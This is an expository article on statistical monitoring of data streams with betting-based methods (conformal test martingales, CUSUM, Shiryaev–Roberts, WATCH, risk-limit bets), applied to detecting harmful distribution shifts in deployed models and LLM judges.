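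Vovk and colleagues gave a conformal bettor the exact probabilities of the Markov chain. The bettor never saw the bits, but he inferred from the p-values how many 1s there had probably been and what the last bit was, and bet accordingly. In runs of 1,000 and 10,000 bits, his capital came very close to what an e-process using the same probabilities would reach, so seeing only p-values reduced his capital very little. In the runs of 1,000 bits with a change probability of 0.4, his capital was well above that of the e-process of Ramdas and colleagues. Vovk and colleagues warn against concluding that his method is better, since that e-process had to allow for every Markov chain.

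The choice of alternative can matter more than the choice of method. Ramdas and colleagues ran their e-process on 10,000 independent bits whose probability of being 1 rose from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through. Such data are not a Markov chain, but 1s cluster in the second half, so a 1 follows another 1 more often than it follows a 0. This pattern pushed the e-process past 10²⁰. In Vovk's simulation of the same change, the conformal bettor who did not know the probabilities or the time of the change reached 10¹⁹⁵, because his bets allowed for such a change. Ramdas and colleagues also describe an e-process with a change point in its numerator, which should close most of that gap.

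## How should accumulated evidence be turned into an alarm?

The simplest way to monitor a stream of data is to run an ordinary significance test on each new batch and raise an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less. If nothing is wrong, one test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. But 20 independent tests can raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and 100 tests can do so with probability above 99%. Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch, slows this growth because successive tests share most of their data, but a false alarm still eventually becomes almost certain if the tests never stop.

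Ville's rule raises an alarm when a bettor's capital first reaches a threshold c. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1/c, or 5% when c is 20.

### Repeated looks with p-values

Statisticians can also make repeated looks safe with p-values, for example by dividing the allowed probability of a false alarm among the tests. If the k-th test uses the level 0.05/(k(k + 1)), the levels are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on. They add up to 0.05, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the tests go on for ever. The later tests are very strict, with a level of 0.00045 for the tenth and 0.00000005 for the thousandth.

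Clinical trials often use group-sequential designs, which fix the number of looks at the data in advance and account for the data that successive looks share. For five evenly spaced looks at normally distributed data, testing at a level of about 0.016 each time keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at 5%. Splitting the 5% equally, without accounting for the shared data, would allow only 0.01 per look.

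An anytime-valid p-value is a running p-value whose probability of ever falling to α or below is at most α. Ville's inequality implies that 1 divided by the highest capital so far is such a p-value. A bettor whose capital peaked at 20 and then fell to 2 therefore has an e-value of 2 and an anytime-valid p-value of 0.05.

Ramdas (2026) explains in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that every sequential test amounts to a bet. If a rule's probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, then a process that jumps from 0 to 20 when the rule raises an alarm is an e-process. Conformal test martingales, which are betting methods, are themselves built from p-values. The repeated 5% test fails because its guarantee applies only at a single time fixed in advance. A sequential guarantee solves this problem, whether it comes from p-values or from bets.

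### The price of Ville's rule

Ville's rule is slow to detect a late change because capital decays on exchangeable data. For example, the bettor on the shuffled postal digits ended with capital of 0.0142. If the digits had changed then, his capital would have needed to grow about 1,400-fold to reach 20, compared with 20-fold at the start.

The losses continue for as long as the data remain exchangeable. Vovk and colleagues ran the Simple Jumper on a million independent uniform p-values and repeated this 100,000 times. The median final capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, a loss of about 0.4% per observation. The Simple Jumper can gain at most 50% from one observation, so if the data stopped being exchangeable at that point, it would need at least 9,780 more observations to reach a capital of 100. The capital also falls below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic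 can represent, before the 200,000th observation.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* proves that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In its example, the bettor typically loses about 4% of their capital per observation before the change and cannot gain more than 58% from any observation after it. If the change comes after T observations without an alarm, the capital needs at least about 0.09T more observations to recover, even if every bet has the best possible result.

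### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The remedy is to measure growth from a recent starting point. Write Sₙ for the capital after n observations, and suppose it never reaches zero. A bettor who had started with 1 after observation i, and copied the original bettor from then on, would now hold Sₙ/Sᵢ. Two standard procedures combine these ratios:

- CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, raises an alarm when the largest of the ratios Sₙ/S₀, Sₙ/S₁, ..., Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁ reaches c.
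- The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, raises an alarm when their sum, Rₙ, reaches c.

Both procedures can run without storing old values of the capital. Separating the newest ratio, Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁, from the rest of the sum gives

Rₙ = Sₙ/S₀ + ... + Sₙ/Sₙ₋₂ + Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁

= (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁) × (Sₙ₋₁/S₀ + ... + Sₙ₋₁/Sₙ₋₂ + 1)

= (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁)(Rₙ₋₁ + 1), with R₀ = 0.

Vovk describes Rₙ as the value of a portfolio. Before each observation, an investor adds $1 to the portfolio, and the next bet multiplies the total. The CUSUM formula replaces Rₙ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of the previous CUSUM statistic and 1. Both formulas use only the latest multiplier, so a program can rescale the capital from time to time to avoid the numerical problem.

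Here is what happens when two losing bets precede three winning ones:

| Multiplier | Capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 58 |

With a threshold of 20, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both raise an alarm at the fifth observation, when the capital is only 6.

### The expected time to a false alarm

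Suppose the data are exchangeable, however long the stream runs, and let τ be the time of the first Shiryaev–Roberts alarm. Every alarm is then false. Vovk proves that the expected value of τ is at least c. The argument has three steps:

1. Given the earlier p-values, the multiplier Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁ has an expected value of 1. The recursion therefore gives Rₙ an expected value of Rₙ₋₁ + 1, so the portfolio grows on average by exactly the dollar that the investor adds.
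2. The same is true if the investor stops at the alarm or after L observations, whichever comes first. The expected value of the portfolio then equals the expected number of observations, 𝔼[min(τ, L)].
3. If the alarm comes by time L, the portfolio is worth at least c. Its expected value is therefore at least c · Pr(τ ≤ L), and so 𝔼[min(τ, L)] ≥ c · Pr(τ ≤ L).

As L grows, the right-hand side approaches c if an alarm is certain to come eventually, so 𝔼[τ] ≥ c. If there is some chance that no alarm ever comes, 𝔼[τ] is infinite. CUSUM has the same guarantee because the largest ratio never exceeds the sum, so CUSUM never raises its first alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does.

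The proof requires each multiplier to have an expected value of 1 given the past. Successive conformal e-values do not have this property, and *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) accordingly reports that a CUSUM procedure built on them can violate the guarantee.

Volkhonskiy and colleagues used CUSUM on conformal test martingales in 2017. They tracked the logarithm of the capital and reset it to zero whenever it became negative, which is CUSUM on a logarithmic scale. They thought this procedure was no longer theoretically valid and checked false alarms only by simulation. Vovk's theorem gives their procedure a guarantee.

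### Early alarms and long-run frequency

A long average time to a false alarm doesn't by itself prevent early false alarms. For example, a rule that raises an alarm after the first observation with probability one half, and otherwise after observation 1,999,999, takes one million observations on average to raise an alarm.

Shiryaev–Roberts cannot behave like this. Since min(τ, L) is never more than L, the third step of the proof also shows that

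Pr(τ ≤ L) ≤ L/c.

If c is one million, the probability of a false alarm in the first 10,000 observations is at most 1%. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed a general theory of such procedures in *E-detectors*. An e-detector, such as Rₙ, is a nonnegative process whose expected value, whenever the user stops, is at most the expected number of observations up to that time. Ramdas shows that the bound on early alarms still holds for deadlines that depend on the data if L is replaced by the expected deadline. He also proves that every rule satisfying this extended bound comes from an e-detector.

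Vovk proves that if the user resets R to zero after each alarm and continues, false alarms make up at most a fraction 1/c of the observations in the long run. The proof needs more than an expected gap of at least c between alarms. For example, suppose the k-th gap is one observation long with probability 1 − 1/k² and (c − 1)k² + 1 observations long otherwise. Every gap then has expected length c, but because the probabilities 1/k² have a finite sum, long gaps eventually stop occurring, and from then on there is an alarm at every observation. Vovk's proof bounds the gaps by forcing an extra alarm whenever L observations have passed without one. A law of large numbers then applies, and letting L grow gives the bound of 1/c.

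### The retraining experiments

Vovk and colleagues compared the three procedures in their wine experiment, to help decide when a prediction algorithm needs retraining. In each of 1,000 simulations they trained an algorithm on 1,000 white wines and let the Simple Jumper bet on another 1,000 before the switch to red ones. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm:

| Score | Ville, c = 100 | CUSUM, c = 10,000 | Shiryaev–Roberts, c = 1,000,000 |
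|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Signed error, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |

The three procedures have nearly the same delays, but their thresholds give different protection against false alarms. Ville's rule at 100 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, while CUSUM at 10,000 guarantees only that the first false alarm takes at least 10,000 observations on average.

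The near tie also depends on when the change came. After 1,000 unchanged wines, the Simple Jumper's capital is typically about 0.019, so it must grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100. For CUSUM, the capital must grow 10,000-fold from its lowest point. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is typically in the low hundreds, because the most recent starters have lost little, and must grow a few thousandfold. The change in this experiment therefore comes just as Ville's rule is about to become slower than the others, so the results give no direct evidence of how much the others gain when a change comes late.

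In other simulations, Volkhonskiy and colleagues compared conformal CUSUM with versions of CUSUM that use more information about the data. The observations were normally distributed, with a mean that rose by one standard deviation at the 200th, and each method's threshold was set to give a 5% probability of a false alarm before the change. Conformal CUSUM with a nearest-neighbour score and a simple fixed bet had an average delay of 31 observations. The delay was 38 for a version of CUSUM that assumed normal data with unknown means, and 6 for one that was given both distributions exactly. The conformal delay depended heavily on the bet, and was 245 with a betting function that averages the calibrators κp^(κ−1) over all values of κ.

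### Two schedules for retraining

Vovk and colleagues also propose two complete schedules. Both divide the training data into three folds and run three bettors. Each bettor uses a model trained on two folds and bets first on the remaining fold, in shuffled order, and then on the new data. Users still get predictions from a model trained on all three folds.

Under either schedule, the user retrains when two of the three capitals reach 100. On exchangeable data, each capital reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03. A false alarm requires two, so its probability is at most 1.5%. This part of the schedule catches early changes, before the capital has decayed. The schedules differ for later changes.

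The variable schedule suits a user who accepts retraining at unpredictable times. It raises an alarm when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach a threshold equal to the model's intended lifespan in observations, for example one million. Vovk and colleagues simulated a single such statistic on exchangeable data. The average time to an alarm was 1.125 million observations, slightly above the target because the statistic usually overshoots its threshold. The times varied widely, with a median of 781,000 observations and a quarter of the alarms before observation 320,000. A user who needs weeks to plan a retraining may find such variation impractical.

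The fixed schedule sets the retraining date in advance and allows earlier retraining only on strong evidence. It uses CUSUM with a threshold found by simulation. With a threshold of 400,000, 0.82% of 100,000 simulated runs raised a false alarm within one million observations. When two of three statistics must reach the threshold, the false-alarm probability is again at most 1.5%, and the total for the whole schedule is at most 3%.

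The same simulated threshold works for wines, images or documents, because the capital has the same distribution on all exchangeable data. It is also much less conservative than a threshold based on Vovk's theorem. If false alarms continue at the simulated rate, one takes over 100 million observations on average to occur, whereas the theorem guarantees an average of only 400,000.

Both schedules are weak at intermediate times. By about the 900th observation the capital has decayed too far for Ville's rule to be competitive, and a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 is needlessly high for a stream of a few thousand observations. Vovk and colleagues suggest raising the CUSUM threshold over time, with an alarm at observation n if the statistic reaches 4n. In simulations this rule raised a false alarm in 0.79% of runs of one million observations. It is more sensitive than the fixed threshold until observation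 100,000, and they note that it could replace both other rules.

### Fresh starts with Ville's guarantee

A user can avoid most of the decay by spreading the initial capital of 1 over many starting times, much as the earlier method spread an error budget over many tests. For example, a bettor who starts just before observation k can receive 1/(k(k + 1)). These stakes add up to 1, and each stays in cash until its starting time. The total capital is a test martingale, so Ville's inequality still limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

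Suppose the data change after one million observations, and the capital then grows by half with each new observation, which is the Simple Jumper's maximum. The next table gives the growth that a bettor needs from the change onwards:

| Rule | Growth needed | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ville, one start, c = 100 | 10¹⁷²²-fold | 9,780 |
| Ville, spread-out starts, c = 100 | 10¹⁴-fold | 80 |
| CUSUM, c = 400,000 | 400,000-fold | 32 |

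The delay for spread-out starts grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, find that the stricter guarantee adds the same logarithmic delay in a different class of detectors. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* proves that, for changes that come late, a conformal method of this kind with suitable scores and bets is asymptotically as fast as any detector with the same guarantee.

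In one simulation from that paper, spreading the starts detected the change about 350 times faster than Ville's rule when the change came at the latest time tried. This gain is larger than usual because the simulation used an extremely bold bet, which typically loses about 65% of the capital with each uniform p-value.

The paper also identifies a weakness in CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts when the bettor divides the capital among several accounts. Suppose a bold account bets on large p-values, a gentler one bets on small p-values, and they start with equal shares. While nothing is wrong, the bold account loses about 4% per observation and the gentler one about 1%, so after 1,000 observations the bold account typically holds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total. If the p-values then become large, nearly all the capital is in the account betting on small ones, and the total keeps falling for hundreds of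 observations. Dividing by an earlier capital does not help, because the ratio still reflects the uneven split. The paper's remedy is to give each new bettor who starts an equal split. The Simple Jumper partly avoids the problem because it moves 1% of the capital between accounts at every step.

### Which guarantee suits which monitor?

No procedure can have both a finite average time to a false alarm and a probability below 1 of ever raising one, because any chance that the alarm never comes makes the average infinite. The user therefore has to decide which kind of protection matters.

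A monitor that halts a system once should limit the total probability of a false alarm, because one false alarm ends the run. Ville's rule is enough if the run is short or any change is likely to come early. Spread-out starts are better for a long run. If the run length L is known, Shiryaev–Roberts with threshold c can give the same protection, because its false-alarm probability is at most L/c. A 1% limit over one million observations then requires a threshold of 100 million.

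The strict guarantee limits how well any monitor can detect a change. Saha and Ramdas point out that the distribution after a change could equally have been the distribution from the start. A monitor that limits false alarms to 5% for every IID source must therefore have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on a stream that came entirely from the new distribution. If each distribution can produce everything that the other can, a stream that switches to the new one partway through also has some chance of never setting off the alarm. The expected delay is then infinite, although the delay may be short in most runs.

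If a monitor runs for years, and staff investigate each alarm and then restart the monitor, the frequency of false alarms matters more. At 10,000 observations a day, a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of one million allows a long-run average of at most one false alarm per 100 days, or about 18 in five years. Raising the threshold to ten million reduces this limit to about two. The extra delay is small, since the statistic only has to grow another tenfold. With the Simple Jumper, that can take as few as six observations after a strong change, but it could take hundreds after a weak one.

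## How can a monitor allow for changes that are expected or harmless?

A conformal test martingale raises an alarm when the data stop being exchangeable, whether or not the system has become unsafe. Suppose a hospital uses a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. If the program has missed 30% of cases since its first day, its errors are exchangeable, so no bet against exchangeability has a positive expected gain. If the hospital then opens a clinic for students, its patients become younger and probably easier to predict. The bettor's capital can now grow enough to raise an alarm, leading staff to investigate a change that has done no harm.

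In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) object that the retraining schedules of Vovk and colleagues can raise alarms over harmless changes. They argue that unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to use, and that an alarm should depend on whether a chosen measure of harm has risen appreciably. A score based on prediction errors solves only part of the problem, since a bettor can also win, and so trigger an alarm, when the errors become unusually small.

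A monitor can allow for expected or harmless changes by using a different null hypothesis, without changing the betting method. It can widen the null to include the expected changes, or test the relevant safety claim instead of exchangeability.

### Weighted p-values

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) widens the null hypothesis to include shifts in the inputs. The mix of patients may change, as long as the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so that a patient of a given age and condition is as likely to develop sepsis as before.

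An ordinary conformal p-value gives each of the n + 1 observations a weight of 1/(n + 1). A weighted conformal p-value allows the weights to differ, provided they add up to 1:

p = (total weight of observations scoring higher than the new one) + θ × (total weight of those scoring the same, the new one included)

Here θ is again a random number between 0 and 1. The correct weight for an observation is the probability, given the bag, that it came last. If only the inputs have shifted, and only for the newest observation, each observation's weight is proportional to how much more common its input has become.

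For example, suppose a hospital's patients used to be two thirds young and one third old, and the proportions then swap. Of nine calibration patients from before the swap, six are young, with scores from 1 to 6, and three are old, with scores of 7, 8 and 9. A new patient is old and scores 8.5. With θ = 1, the ordinary p-value is 2/10. But old patients are now twice as common as before and young ones half as common, so each old patient gets weight 2 and each young one 1/2. The weights of all ten patients add up to 11, and those of the patients scoring at least 8.5 add up to 4, so the weighted p-value is 4/11, or about 0.36. Without the weights, the increase in old patients would produce too many small p-values, and a bettor would profit from the change in ages alone.

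A bettor's capital is a test martingale only if successive p-values are also independent. The first versions of the paper wrongly claimed that they are independent for any distribution, provided the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues credit a review by the AI model Claude Opus 5 with leading them to the gap, and their corrected version gives a counterexample with three bits. The first two bits are tosses of a fair coin. The third is 1 if the first two are 0, 1, is 0 if they are 1, 0, and is otherwise another fair toss. Each bit is its own score. Every weighted p-value is exactly uniform, but someone who bets on a small third p-value whenever the second is below 1/2 can multiply the money staked by 13/12 on average.

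The corrected theorem allows each observation to depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Independent observations meet this condition, so the theorem still covers a shift in inputs.

### Estimating the shift during deployment

Nobody tells the hospital how its patients have changed, so WATCH estimates the weights as the data arrive:

1. At first all weights are equal. A second bettor sees only the inputs and bets on how far each one lies from its nearest neighbour.
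2. When this second bettor's capital passes a preset threshold, WATCH starts to train a classifier to tell recent inputs from earlier ones. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability of 0.8 of being recent, the input has become about 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common.
3. WATCH updates the classifier after each observation and computes weighted p-values from it. The calibration data stay fixed from the moment the estimation starts.

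The two bettors together suggest a diagnosis:

| Bettor on inputs | Main bettor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Does not win | A shift in inputs that the weights can correct |
| Wins | Wins | A shift in inputs too extreme to correct |
| Does not win | Wins | A change in the relation between inputs and labels |

The diagnosis can be wrong if two changes coincide. If older patients and a more dangerous strain of bacteria arrive in the same month, both bettors win, and staff may blame the patients' ages when the strain is the more urgent problem.

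### What estimated weights do to the guarantee

By Ville's inequality, the main bettor reaches a capital of c with probability at most 1/c if both the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the weights are correct. An alarm may therefore mean only that a poor classifier produced the wrong weights. Prinster and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data in which a straight line cannot separate old inputs from new ones. The main bettor raised an alarm when the classifier was logistic regression, which can draw only straight lines, even though the prediction sets had become more reliable, but it raised none when the classifier was a neural network.

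Fixing the calibration data weakens the guarantee further. The exact weights would require summing over an enormous number of orderings, so WATCH compares each new observation only with the fixed calibration set. The p-values all depend on that set, and the theorem directly covers only the first of them. As in the experiment with colon images, a small calibration set can be unrepresentative, and new scores may then exceed the calibration scores more often than the p-values imply. A bettor who noticed could win even if the data had not changed. Drawing fresh calibration data for every new observation would restore the guarantee. Prinster and colleagues instead add to the null hypothesis the assumption that the calibration scores have exactly the true distribution. This assumption is never quite true, but the error probably matters little with the thousands of calibration observations in their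 tabular experiments.

WATCH is also designed to break the guarantee when a new input is so unlike the calibration data that its own weight reaches α. The prediction set at level α then has to include every label, so WATCH sets θ to 0, which makes the p-value too small and increases the capital. This is sensible because a monitor should react when predictions become useless, but the 1/c limit does not apply to the resulting alarms.

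### How WATCH performed

Prinster and colleagues first tested a harmless shift, using a US survey of medical spending. After 500 test observations, they made younger and better-educated people more common. Ordinary prediction sets still met, and even exceeded, their 90% coverage target, but an ordinary conformal test martingale, averaged over 200 runs, raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and the weighted prediction intervals became narrower while keeping their coverage.

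They also ran image classifiers on deliberately corrupted pictures, and counted an alarm as unnecessary if most of the pictures were still clean or the corruption was mild. On handwritten digits, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary martingale. On mildly corrupted colour photographs, the figures were 12.2 and 34.3. WATCH missed slightly more real changes than the ordinary martingale on the digits (2.9 against 2.4) and the mildly corrupted photographs (6.6 against 5.9), but fewer on badly corrupted photographs. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had mixed corrupted images into WATCH's validation data to help it estimate the weights.

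A third set of experiments changed the labels themselves, 100 observations after deployment. The baseline was Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which here tested whether the prediction sets missed the true label more often than before. The table gives the average delay in observations. The first two columns limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the last two require an average of at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm:

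| Data | WATCH, Ville | Baseline, sequential test | WATCH, Shiryaev–Roberts | Baseline, change detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast as the baseline, but under the looser one it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. The baseline also used less information, since it recorded only whether each prediction set missed the label, while WATCH's p-values also reflect how unusual the label was. The weights did not speed up detection, since an ordinary conformal test martingale had delays within four observations of WATCH's under the stricter guarantee. The benefit of weighting is that it avoids unnecessary alarms.

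### Betting against a claimed error rate

A shift that WATCH accepts can still do harm. Suppose the sepsis program is wrong about 1% of young patients and 10% of old ones. If the proportions of young and old patients swap, its overall error rate rises from 4% to 7%. The relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, so with correct weights the main bettor can't expect to make money. If the hospital was promised an error rate of at most 5%, it should also test whether the rate has risen above that.

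Let x be 1 if the program errs on a case and 0 if it does not. On every case, the bettor multiplies his capital by

1 + 5(x − 0.05).

Each error multiplies the monitor's capital by 5.75, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.75. If the second and fifth of five cases are errors, a starting capital of 1 becomes 0.75, 4.31, 3.23, 2.43 and finally about 13.9.

If the probability of an error is r, the expected multiplier is 1 + 5(r − 0.05), so the bet is fair when r is 0.05 and unfavourable when r is smaller. If the error rate never exceeds 0.05, as claimed, the capital is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Within that limit, the error rate can vary from case to case and depend on everything that has happened so far, so the cases need not be exchangeable.

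This is Skeptic's game against a Forecaster who announces an interval instead of a single probability. The supplier's claim sets a price range of [0, 0.05] for a ticket that pays 1 if the program errs. Skeptic can buy tickets at 0.05, and he buys five for each unit of capital. An error leaves him with 1 − 0.25 + 5 = 5.75, and a correct answer with 0.75. He could also sell tickets, but only at 0, so selling can never bring a profit. He therefore has no bet with a positive expected profit if the program errs less often than claimed. In Walley's terms, the claim is the credal set of all distributions with an error probability of at most 0.05.

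Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build their monitor on a game of this kind, in which the forecaster's guess may not exceed a chosen risk level. They test separately whether each candidate decision threshold keeps the risk within that level.

The monitor now detects a system that is steadily unsafe. With an error rate of 30% from the first day, the capital typically reaches 20 after about nine cases. But a stake of 5 suits only large violations. The capital grows in the long run only at error rates above about 14%, so the bettor loses money if the true rate is 10%, twice what the supplier promised. The best stake against a rate of 10% is about 1.05, and even then the capital takes about 145 cases to reach 20. As with conformal bets, the bettor can divide his capital among several stakes. Small violations are still slow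 to detect with any stake, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise derives an expected delay that varies inversely with the increase in harm.

### Increases over a measured baseline

Often nobody has promised a fixed error rate, and the user wants to know whether a model has become worse than it was in testing. Podkopaev and Ramdas's null hypothesis is that the risk in use, meaning the expected loss, exceeds the earlier risk by no more than a chosen tolerance. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm. Neither risk is known, so the monitor compares two confidence bounds:

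- An upper bound on the earlier risk, computed once from labelled data held back for the purpose.
- A lower bound on the risk in use, updated with each new label and valid at all times simultaneously.

The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the later error rate exceeds the upper bound on the earlier error rate by more than the tolerance. For example, if the upper bound is 6% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the lower bound must exceed 11%. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

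When the data keep drifting, the test concerns the average risk since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. After 10,000 cases with an error rate of 2%, another 500 cases at 20% raise the average only to about 2.9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every observation, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of observations. In Prinster and colleagues' experiments on the medical data, it took about 82 seconds, compared with less than one second for WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts. The bet against a fixed limit doesn't have this problem because its expected multiplier is at most 1 whatever came before, so the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts recursions and their guarantees apply to it unchanged.

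### Sets of permitted distributions

One can bet against a whole model of how a system should behave, as well as against a single number such as an error rate. Engineers sometimes prove that an autonomous agent is safe in a mathematical model of its surroundings, but the proof holds in reality only if the model is right. A model learned from limited data is almost certainly wrong in detail, so a test of its exact probabilities would eventually reject nearly every such model. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, instead test a "robust" model, which permits a set of distributions for the next step after each possible history. They rule out exchangeability as the null hypothesis because an agent's next position depends on its current one.

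In the main example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. The model allows each intended move to succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but a wind blowing to the right raises the probability to 0.95 for moves in that direction. One possible bet multiplies the bettor's capital by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. The highest expected multiplier under the model is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1, so the bet is valid. If the agent always moves right in this wind, the capital grows from 1 to 20 in about 67 steps.

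Kurečka and colleagues recommend a general way of making such bets. The bettor states a suspected distribution q, finds the closest permitted distribution p, and uses q/p as the multiplier. The closest distribution is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average growth in log capital from betting on q against p when q is true. For example, 1 + 5(x − 0.05) is the best bet for someone who suspects an error rate of 28.75%. The closest permitted rate is 5%, so the multiplier is 0.2875/0.05 = 5.75 after an error and 0.7125/0.95 = 0.75 otherwise. If the suspected distribution is itself permitted, then p equals q, the multiplier is always 1, and the bettor stakes nothing.

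They prove that these step-by-step bets are sufficient. For any monitor that limits the probability of a false alarm to α, some bettor who multiplies fair bets reaches 1/α no later than the monitor raises its alarm, on every history the model allows. The theorem assumes finitely many possible outcomes and a set of permitted distributions with finitely many corners. Such a result is impossible for exchangeability, where no bet on the next observation can ever gain. The cases differ because a robust model specifies its permitted distributions separately after each history, like the prices in de Cooman and Hermans's trees, so switching between permitted distributions never leads outside the null hypothesis.

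The theorem doesn't identify the winning bettor, so Kurečka and colleagues spread the initial capital over many. They describe each possible next step by a few numerical features, such as its coordinates, and each way of weighting those features defines a bettor. They prove that, as the permitted false-alarm probability goes to zero, this mixture detects a discrepancy as fast as the best single bettor. The guarantee is weak for short runs. With two features between −1 and 1, 1,000 steps and a typical choice of settings, it allows the mixture to hold as little as one 18-millionth of the best single bettor's capital. It also covers only bets that the chosen features can express, and it assumes an exact mixture, whereas the experiments used 300 randomly drawn weightings.

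The choice of features had a large effect on a line of 13 cells where the agent moved left 90% of the time:

| What the bettor uses | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 130 |
| Coordinates of the cells | 350 |
| Only the probabilities predicted by the model | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and move | 2,100 |

Coordinates work well as features because the wind is the same everywhere, so evidence from one cell applies to all the others. An engineer who doesn't anticipate this kind of error might choose less useful features. If the agent moves left and right equally often, a bettor who uses only a score of the predicted probabilities can't detect the wind, because the errors for the two directions cancel.

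The full experiments cover 925 combinations of simulated system and model. In the 148 where the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit. In the others, the researchers counted only runs in which a bettor who knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for an earlier method based on scores and 21.5% for one that estimates each transition separately. These runs used features taken only from the model's predictions. In the 25 grid-world cases, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of detections.

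### What each monitor needs

| Null hypothesis | What the user must supply | A danger it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | A score | A system that was unsafe from the start |
| Only the inputs shift (WATCH) | Labels and a good estimator of the shift | More errors because hard cases became common |
| Harm stays within a limit | Labels, a measure of harm and a limit | Any harm that the measure leaves out |
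| A set of permitted distributions | A model of permitted behaviour and useful features | Dangerous behaviour that the model permits |

Getting labels is often the main obstacle. The monitor needs at least some of them, according to the documentation of MAPIE, an open-source library that includes Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. When labels are scarce, the documentation recommends *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), whose method also tests for an excessive rise in the average risk.

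A bettor against a fixed limit can reduce the amount of checking by betting on only a random sample of cases. If auditors check one case in ten, chosen at random, the claim that at most 5% are errors applies equally to the checked cases. The bet remains valid but takes about ten times as long to build up evidence. If they check only cases that look suspicious, more than 5% of those may be errors even when the claim is true, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

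The harm must also be common enough to observe. Suppose a supplier claims at most one disaster per million cases. A bettor can stake 0.1% of his capital on each case, losing the stake if the case is safe and multiplying his capital by about 1,000 if a disaster happens. One early disaster would then refute the claim, but only after the harm is done. To get a warning beforehand, the user has to find a more frequent, less serious failure that tends to precede disasters, and set a limit on that.

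## How have betting-based monitors performed on AI systems?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test betting-based monitors on language models, AI agents and learned controllers, with mixed results. False alarms stayed within the guaranteed limit in a study that drew its test items at random, but a monitor on real forecasting data raised an alarm in every run. In a direct comparison on language models, simple thresholds did about as well as a betting test.

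### A judge that changes without notice

Companies that run chatbots often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. If the average grade falls, the chatbot may have become worse, or the judge's supplier may have updated the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases with 200 fixed items, called anchors, that people graded before monitoring began. For every five new answers, the current judge regrades one anchor drawn at random.

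The null hypothesis is that the average gap between the judge's grade and the human grade is what it was at the start, whatever has happened so far. Grades run from 0 to 1, and Li rescales the gap so that 0.5 means agreement and 0.4 means that the judge graded 0.2 lower. If the average gap was 0.5 at the start, a bettor who expects a stricter judge multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(0.5 − gap),

which is 1.1 for a gap of 0.4 and a stake λ of 1. Other bettors expect a more lenient judge. With five grading criteria there are ten bettors, and each needs a capital of 100 to raise an alarm, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 10%.

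This guarantee is credible because the anchors are drawn at random from a fixed set, so they don't come in clusters or change with the seasons, as users' questions may. But the starting average is exact only if the judge always gives the same item the same grade. If grades vary from call to call, the recorded average is slightly wrong, and a bettor could eventually profit from the error.

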